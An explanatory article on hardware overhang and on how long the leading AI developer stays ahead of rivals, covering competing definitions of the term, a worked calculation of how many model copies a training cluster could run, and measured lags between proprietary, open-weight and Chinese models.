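# Hardware overhang and how long a lead in AI training lasts

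## What is a hardware overhang, and what does it have to do with a lead?

A hardware overhang exists when the world has more usable computer chips than current artificial intelligence (AI) systems use. Developers can then scale up a new method, or spend more, without waiting for more chips to be made. Writers on AI have used the term since at least 2010, mostly in arguments about how abruptly very capable systems might arrive. An overhang also affects how long the developer of the most capable system stays ahead of its competitors. Spare chips let that developer run its new system on a large scale from the first day, but they also let a competitor that has learned the method repeat the work without delay.

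### Training and inference

Developers use chips both to train large AI models and to run them. In training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (short pieces of text, each about three quarters of an English word) and keeps adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Engineers measure compute, the computing work that training or inference takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

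As a rule of thumb, a model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. The active parameters are the ones used for that token, which in many large models are only some of the total. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the software must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to change each parameter.

Per token, then, training takes only three times as much computation as inference, but a training run processes far more tokens than a single copy of the model does. One copy that writes 10 tokens a second produces about 78 million tokens in 90 days. A training run has to process trillions in a similar time, so the developer has to split the work across a great many chips, often tens of thousands. Running a single copy requires little more than enough chips to hold the parameters in memory, which may mean one server.

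### Lag, capability gap and catch-up time

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given time. The developer at the frontier is the leader, and the rest are followers. Outsiders can usually test only released models, so most public comparisons describe the released frontier, even though a company may be using a stronger model internally.

When people say a follower is "six months behind", they are describing a lag, the calendar time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. When they say it is "well behind", they usually mean a capability gap, the difference between the two at one moment. Suppose a leader scores 40 on a test in January, 60 in July and 100 the following January, and a follower reaches each score exactly six months later. The lag stays at six months, but the gap doubles from 20 points in July to 40 points the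 following January because the leader's progress has sped up.

Catch-up time is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped advancing. In this example it is six months if the follower keeps advancing at the same pace, though that pace could change. A follower that has been learning from the leader's newest model will slow down if the leader withdraws that model, and one that sees first place within reach may spend more. Past lags are evidence about catch-up time, but they were all recorded while the leader was still advancing.

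### Competing meanings of the term

In October 2010 Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a conference talk on what would happen if software were the last obstacle to human-level AI. Sandberg summarised it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), where "singularity" means runaway growth in machine intelligence. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level system will run on something close to the largest machine its builders can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies, and growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the last obstacle, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When somebody finds them, the available hardware can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones.

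Sandberg and Shulman thought the historical record favoured the view that software was the main obstacle to human-level AI. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. They concluded that if human-level AI came late, it would probably also come suddenly, with strong first-mover advantages (lasting benefits from being first) and a temptation to compromise on safety.

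The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used it for a situation in which, by the time someone creates human-level software, enough computing power already exists to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. He argued that a project at that point could increase its computing power by several orders of magnitude by buying more hardware, and that custom chips might add another one or two. He also allowed for the opposite case, in which a large project builds the first such system on expensive supercomputers and nobody can scale it up cheaply. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) calls the same idea a "computing overhang" and describes a scenario in which AIs are copied across the existing hardware until they outnumber people.

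*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. Soon after the first such system, there are then probably a great many. If the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

An early objection appears in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One participant asked why a project would reach human level with cheap hardware still unused. If more hardware helps, the builders should have bought it already, when their system was weaker. Another participant offered two replies. Perhaps a system cannot use the extra resources until it crosses some threshold, though someone must then explain the threshold. Or perhaps a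 human-level system can earn or steal resources that its builders never had, which seems to matter only for a very small project.

The objection works well against *unused* chips but much less well against the chips that did the training. Sandberg and Shulman assumed that a system at the limit of what its builders could afford would leave no room for copies. This no longer follows if, as the LessWrong user hippke argued in the August 2020 post *Measuring hardware overhang*, creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it. Hippke noted that a system that took a lot of compute to create might afterwards run on many modest machines. A developer can therefore exhaust its budget on training and still end up with an overhang.

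Two other uses of the term have little to do with copies. The glossary of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, defines a computing overhang as a situation where new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently than earlier algorithms did. It gives the example of a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

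The remaining use of the term concerns the size of training runs. In July 2020, shortly after OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3, Andy Jones asked *Are we in an AI overhang?* He thought that developers could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful, and that GPT-3 would prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger, on timelines "measured in months". Nine months later, no developer had publicised a run close to that size. This kind of overhang consists of chips and money, and has no effect until someone with authority over both decides to use them.

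The LessWrong post *Taboo “compute overhang”* advises people to avoid the term or define it each time, because it has so many meanings. Its author asked friends what they understood by it, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement means nothing unless it specifies the methods. If there had to be a standard definition, the post would prefer that there is an overhang to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". The discussion below the post adds that the relevant hardware is what a laboratory uses and could use if it wanted to, not the global supply.

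A commenter on the same post suggested separating overhangs before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level in all areas. A pre-AGI overhang exists if researchers could find an algorithm sufficient for AGI before they have scaled training runs to the largest attainable size. That might be true because current algorithms would be enough with more compute, or because researchers are close to a decisive insight. A post-AGI overhang is the difference between the intelligence the first AGI's builders got out of their training compute and the intelligence a better design would get out of the same amount. There will probably be such an overhang because the first design will probably be inefficient. AI systems that work on improving themselves could then close it quickly.

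Discussing leads requires distinguishing two kinds of overhang. An inference overhang means that enough chips exist to run very many copies of a powerful system as soon as it is trained. A training overhang means that developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger with chips and money already available. One can exist without the other. For example, a developer that puts every chip it can get into a single training run has no training overhang left, but it has a large inference overhang when the run ends.

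### How many copies could one training cluster run?

A rough calculation gives a sense of the size. Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The chips perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. Suppose that the finished model has 100 billion active parameters, so that each token costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The same chips could then produce at most

(6.4 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 320 million tokens a second.

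If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, about three times as fast as a person speaks, that makes 32 million copies.

The calculation assumes that the developer uses the whole cluster for inference, that the chips do arithmetic as fast as they did in training, and that each token takes only 2 FLOP per active parameter. Let *N* be the number of active parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *T* the length of the run in seconds, and *r* the number of tokens each copy writes per second. Training performs 6*ND*/*T* FLOP per second and each copy needs 2*Nr*, so the cluster can run 3*D*/(*Tr*) copies. *N* cancels out, but model size still matters when training compute is fixed, because a larger model trains on fewer tokens. The run in the example would cover about 830 trillion tokens. If the developer had spent the same compute on a model with a trillion active parameters, the run would have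 covered 83 trillion tokens, and the cluster could run 3.2 million copies.

Memory lowers the figure further. To write one token, a chip must fetch the active parameters from memory, and for a single copy this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Operators reduce this delay by running many copies together so that they share each fetch. But each copy keeps its own record of the text so far, which takes up more memory as the text grows and limits how many copies can share a chip. A model that uses only some of its parameters on each token must still keep all of them in memory. Training suffers less from these problems because the chips process long stretches of text in parallel. Chips therefore tend to have lower utilisation, the share of their theoretical speed that they achieve, when generating text than when training.

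If inference ran at a tenth of the arithmetic rate of training, the developer could run 320,000 copies of the larger model instead of 3.2 million. It would also want some of its chips for paying customers and for its next training run. The remaining chips could still run a great many copies, enough to support the case for an inference overhang. How much each copy is worth depends on what the model can do, which this calculation doesn't measure.

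### An overhang measured in chess

Chess is one of the few fields where someone has tried to measure an overhang directly. Programs from different decades can play each other and be compared on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke asked how old a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software.

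The modern software was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical chess programs, which search many positions and do not use a neural network. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slowed-down versions of itself, with some older programs for calibration. To simulate slower machines, Hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine, then used estimates of processor speed to match each limit to a year. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at the speed of a 1994 desktop processor, three years before his 1997 match. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years at its greatest, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

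A year later hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish could examine on actual old processors. This moved the date at which Stockfish could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Contemporary PC programs reached that level only around 2006, so the gap was still about ten years, though the earlier method would have put it nearer fifteen. The new data also showed that halving compute hurt Stockfish much more on slow machines. Starting from a fast machine, the first halving lowered its rating by 14 Elo points and the fourth by 35, while the last three lowered it by 277, 201 and 335.

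The reverse test, running old software on new hardware, was harder to arrange. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke first played a program from the 1990s against a current version of Stockfish. The older program lost all 1,000 games, so hippke could not tell how much worse it was. Comparing Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021 worked better. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, while good consumer processors became only about 8 times faster in those years. Based only on fast games, hippke attributed 30 to 50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to algorithms.

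These results are good evidence that better methods can improve performance as much as a decade of hardware progress. They measure an overhang in the glossary's sense, of algorithms that get more out of existing computers, but they provide little evidence about inference or training overhangs. Stockfish 8 has no separate training stage that takes far more compute than running the program, and the copies in the calculation above come from that difference. Neural networks also seem to run less well on older hardware. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a program built on a neural network, needed about twice the compute of Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old processor, and larger networks may not fit into an old machine's memory.

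Another difficulty is that the experiment relies on hindsight. Nobody in 1997 could have exploited the overhang, because nobody had written the software. The experiment also doesn't set an upper limit on the overhang, since a better program than Stockfish may exist. Measuring today's AI overhang would require knowing how good the algorithms of the 2030s will be.

### Effects on a lead

An inference overhang helps the leader first. The day training ends, the leader can have a very large number of copies working while a follower has none. If the copies are good enough to do AI research, the leader can use them to build the next system, and the capability gap may widen before any follower has matched the first system. Bostrom's worry about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, starts from possibilities like this.

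Chips in the hands of followers work against the leader. In the case that Sandberg and Shulman feared, where software is the last obstacle, plenty of hardware is already in place and only the insight is missing. The lead then lasts about as long as the insight stays secret or nobody else hits on it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected little comfort there: if one team had built a human-level AI and kept it safely confined, they wrote, other teams were "probably not far behind". A training overhang has a similar effect, because a follower that sees a larger run succeed can order one of its own without waiting for new chips. (Some people argue that a pause in training would build up exactly such an overhang.)

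How quickly a follower can use its chips depends on which training method it knows and whether it has the finished parameters. A follower with a tenth as many chips as the cluster in the calculation above, all of the same kind, would need 900 days to repeat the run if it knew only the leader's method. If it found a method that needed a tenth of the compute, it would need 90 days. If it had the finished parameters, because the leader published them or somebody stole them, it could skip training and start up to 3.2 million copies of the 100-billion-parameter model, on the same generous assumptions that gave the leader 32 million.

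## How long have rivals taken to match the leading model?

Since 2024, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have typically appeared two to six months after a proprietary model with the same test score. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The leading American companies are closer together than that, and the top model has changed every few weeks. All these figures depend on which tests are used and which dates the lag is measured between.

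### Counting back from a release date

The usual method starts from a follower's new model and works backwards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) started from the day a model's weights (its trained parameters) became public and looked for the first day on which a released proprietary model had scored at least as high. The time between the two days is the lag at release. He used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because its Progress Index puts models from different years on a common scale.

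Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model when Raschka published his comparison on 3 December, 93 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1. The lag at release was 64 days, but the standing lag had reached 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a follower publishes a better model.

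Averaging the lag only over release days understates how far behind followers are on a typical day. If followers released a new model every 100 days, and each was 64 days behind at release, their lag would grow from 64 to 164 days before the next release and would average 114 days.

Raschka's other figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026 the lag was 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December. Ergo was the best American open-weight model at the time, about three months behind the best Chinese one.

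A model can match an older leading model after a fairly short lag and still trail the current best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same method to a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, nine points higher.

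A leader usually wants to know how long its newest model will stay unmatched, rather than how far behind its rivals are now. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both in July 2026, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* By these estimates, Kimi K3 was about five months behind the US frontier, and Chinese developers would need almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The nine-month figure is a forecast that assumes past growth continues.

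Analysts still have to forecast even if they average only the lags for the leader's recent models that followers have already matched. That average is skewed toward models that were matched quickly, because those that take longer haven't been matched yet. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, addresses this by assigning each lag to the date of the follower's model. This makes the present comparable with the past, but it doesn't show how long followers will take to match the current leader.

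### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) can track the frontier for long, because almost every model fails at first and later almost every model gets close to full marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

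score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with difficulty *D* = 150 and *a* = 0.2, models rated 150, 160 and 170 should score 50%, 88% and 98%. The first ten points of capability add 38 percentage points to the score, and the next ten add only 10.

Epoch's software estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. The ratings of two models can therefore be compared even if the models were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

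Epoch AI set the scale of its index by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was new, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so one point represents about 26 days of progress at the frontier.

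New results can change older models' ratings, because the software refits all the ratings together. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier at about seven points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the data for Epoch AI's May 2026 update, o3 is rated 147.3 and GPT-5 150.0, a gap of less than three points. Comparing point gaps from different editions of the index is therefore unreliable.

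By this index, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for about a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July 2026 that no model had led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times. The median model led for about seven weeks.

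The Decoder links the short tenures to stiffer competition, but also notes that the jumps between leading models have become smaller. Smaller jumps shorten tenures even if rivals work no faster, because a rival needs less improvement to take the lead. GPT-4, by contrast, was unusually far ahead when it was released.

Seven weeks is also how long a single model holds the record, which can be shorter than its developer's lead because developers sometimes replace their own best model. In Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, o1 comes directly after o1-mini and o3-pro directly after o3, and all four are from OpenAI.

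Some of the leads were too narrow to establish who was ahead. In Epoch's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, all released between February and April 2026, have ratings from 156.1 to 156.7, each with a confidence interval more than ten points wide. Part of that uncertainty probably affects all three models alike, so the intervals overstate the uncertainty about their order, but a gap of about half a point is still weak evidence that the leader changed.

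### Lags on other measures

Most other series compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, or Chinese models with American ones, so they track followers that are further behind than the leader's closest rival. On the ECI, the best open-weight models trailed by about three months on average in Epoch's analysis of October 2025, and by four months from January 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

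Government testers have mostly reported longer lags. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that these models lagged by four to seven months in cyber capability, the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

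The lower end of AISI's range comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

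AISI also cautioned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index. Because the tests differ, the two results don't establish that the lag grew after July.

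The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence of the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. The analysts found a gap of only 3% in October 2026.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to slow AI development. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he put the usual gap between leading US developers at no more than a few months, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. Unlike outside testers, Amodei knows what his own company has not released, but he has to guess about his competitors. He also used the estimate to argue that a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice, and shorter leads strengthen that argument.

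| Source | Comparison | Date or period | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, ECI | October 2025 | About 3 months | Time |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and proprietary models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Time |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, ECI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Time |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months | Time |
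| AISI | Open-weight and proprietary models, cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Time |
| AISI | Open-weight and proprietary models, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Time |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and proprietary models, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Time |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | Chinese and US models, LiveBench | Early 2026, May, October | 15%, 9%, 3% | Scores |
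| Amodei, in Freedom Bunker | Leading US developers | November 2026 | Rarely more than a few months | Time (a judgement) |
| Amodei, in Freedom Bunker | US developers and Chinese models | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Time (a judgement) |

Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages are the only figures in the table that compare scores, and they can't be converted into months. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100, which is 14% more than the 16.6 points Anthropic's model missed. Percentage gaps between scores also tend to shrink as both models approach the maximum score. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

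The percentage gap between two models can vary widely depending on the index. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which Raschka used in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below Claude Fable 5.2, the leading proprietary model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gave their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index as 47 for Kimi and 65 for Claude, which puts Kimi 28% lower.

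Even within the ECI, the size of the lead depends on whether it is measured in points or months. Epoch's four-month lag for 2026 went with an average gap of eight points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months of progress. This may be partly because the frontier moves in jumps. If a new leader raises the record from 146 to 153, the lag is counted from that leader's release date whether a follower later scores 147 or 153. Scaling01 recommends fitting smooth trend lines to the scores of both leaders and followers instead. For Kimi K3, this raised the estimated lag on the ECI from about five months to six, though a trend line can also miss a real change of pace.

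### Coding and other work

Kimi K3 came closer to the leading American models than earlier Chinese models did, but the gap depends on the kind of work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in tests by the evaluator Arena. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12.

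By scaling01's count, 24 of those 35 benchmarks tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. None tested cyber capability or the handling of long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark among them. Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of difficult mathematics problems. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of the most recent frontier models.

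These differences also affect the combined indices. Scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, where its rating was provisional. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index by weight, which may suit a customer who wants help with such tasks. The claim that China had caught up was defensible for front-end coding, but for general capability it was wrong, or at least went far beyond the evidence.

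The lag is also longer in spatial reasoning. Epoch tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

Models with equal scores can also differ in cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at advertised prices. GLM-5.2 arrived four months later, but a user who cares mainly about cost might not consider it behind.

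### Tuning to the tests

A developer can raise its benchmark scores by training on similar problems, or on the benchmark's own questions if they have leaked. If followers do this more than leaders, the measured lag will be shorter than the real one. Epoch AI acknowledges some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune for benchmarks more aggressively, and says its index could therefore understate the gap.

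*How far behind are open models* looked for the effect by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers can't easily obtain. For each benchmark it set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first proprietary model crossed a threshold to when an open-weight model did. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, which agrees with Raschka's 130 days. Across about 110 such measurements, the recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

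Tuning is the natural explanation, but other faults in the data could also lengthen the private lag:

- People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, so as to keep the questions secret. A badly configured host can lower a model's score.
- Random variation helps whoever gets more attempts, and testers usually run more proprietary models. One lucky score starts the clock early.
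- Some of the private benchmarks were not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, for example, which may have raised proprietary scores.
- All the benchmarks in the reasoning category were private, so a real weakness in reasoning would look the same as tuning.

The post also relied on judgement to decide which measurements to keep. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the first selection, and people sometimes overruled it. The difference between public and private tests is large enough that tuning probably accounts for some of it, but the data can't show how much.

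In an older example, a private test showed a much longer lag than a general index. Raschka's figure of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B counts from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. On WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same model only matched the original GPT-4, a lag of more than a year, according to the post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

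### Models that outsiders cannot test

Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models. For instance, Anthropic gave its employees access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

Release delays distort the measured lag only if the leader and the follower hold their models back for different lengths of time. If the leader waits three months before release and the follower waits one, the public lag is two months too short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is roughly the situation between the United States and China, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds about two months to Epoch's average lag of seven months. The direction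 of this correction is plausible, but its size is a personal estimate.

Even a public release can have two dates. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. The lag is 11 days shorter when measured to the first date, which is the relevant one for competition for customers, than when measured to the date people can download the model.

### Has the lag become shorter?

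Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time needed to catch up has shortened. They think models from all years shouldn't be judged by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They divide the record into eras of early scaling, reasoning models and agentic models. At the start of each era, one developer jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long to match the first proprietary model as in the previous one.

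Three eras allow only two comparisons, which is weak evidence of a trend. Rivals are also measured against the first model of each era, which its developer soon replaces, so they could match it sooner than before and still be just as far behind the current frontier.

Measurements against the moving frontier show no consistent trend in the lag. The lag AISI measured on cyber tasks shortened between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, and *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Tom's Hardware reported late in 2026 that the lag might reach nine months as chips and rivals' outputs became harder to access. It cited the wide gap on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed how it calculates that index, and Chinese models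 did worse on some of the added tests.

Coding explains much of the apparent narrowing. In *Prediction*, a post on the AI company Doubleword's blog, Dborin (2026) found that the lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and that a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, including that index, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately.

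Dborin himself doubted the forecast that the straight line implied. When 3 December came, the standing lag on Raschka's index was 93 days.

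## By what means do followers catch up?

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, by estimates ranging from about threefold to sixtyfold. A follower can therefore match an older leading model just by waiting for methods that need less compute. It can shorten the wait by learning from the leader's publications, staff or model outputs, by obtaining the leader's trained parameters, or by getting more chips. Most followers probably do several of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

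### The access effect and the performance effect

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a framework around such falls in cost. They attribute the falls to hardware that performs more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations. In their notation, the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment *i* is

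*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time.

Any such improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and his co-authors call the access effect. It also lets each developer get better performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect. The largest spender benefits from this too, so the leader has usually moved ahead by the time a follower reaches its old level.

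In this framework, the leader keeps its margin if it continues to outspend its followers, everyone gets the same improvements, and there is still useful performance to gain. The margin grows if the leader raises its spending faster than the others or keeps some improvements to itself. For example, training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The margin shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then even a very large budget has bought almost no advantage.

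A formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, can put rough numbers on this. The paper introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, though on a different scale, and models capability as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *b* is the quality of the developer's methods, and *k* is how much capability extra compute buys. If the leader and the follower have equally good methods, *b* cancels out and the capability gap is *k* ln(*F*_leader ÷ *F*_follower). Better methods raise both developers by the same amount and leave the gap as it was.

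The paper's average value for *k* is 0.168. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be 0.39 points behind, about 70% of the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The frontier rose by about 0.55 points a year, so the follower would reach each level a little over eight months after the leader. This lag would last as long as the compute ratio and the pace of progress stayed the same. The average combines estimates from three families of Meta's Llama models, which would separately give lags of six to ten months.

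That is close to the seven-month average lag for Chinese models on Epoch's index. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the true compute ratio is uncertain and followers' methods aren't always as good as the leader's.

### How fast does the required compute fall?

A follower may also want to know when it can repeat one particular training run. Suppose the leader used *R* times as much compute as the follower can afford, and the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower can match the original run after

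*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *g* years.

If *R* is 10 and *g* is 3, this gives 2.303 ÷ 1.099 ≈ 2.1 years, or 25 months.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed score had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. The 2025 paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues put the fall at sixfold a year. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It put the fall at sixteenfold or sixtyfold a year, depending on how the results were averaged.

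The table applies each rate to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. The third column assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed. The fourth assumes that it grows fivefold a year, the past growth rate for the largest training runs according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The last column gives the largest compute disadvantage that better methods alone could make up in seven months.

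| Yearly fall in required compute | Source | Time to match, fixed compute | Time to match, compute growing 5x a year | Disadvantage made up in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 25 months | 10 months | 1.9x |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 15 months | 8 months | 2.8x |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 10 months | 6 months | 5x |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted mean | 7 months | 5 months | 11x |

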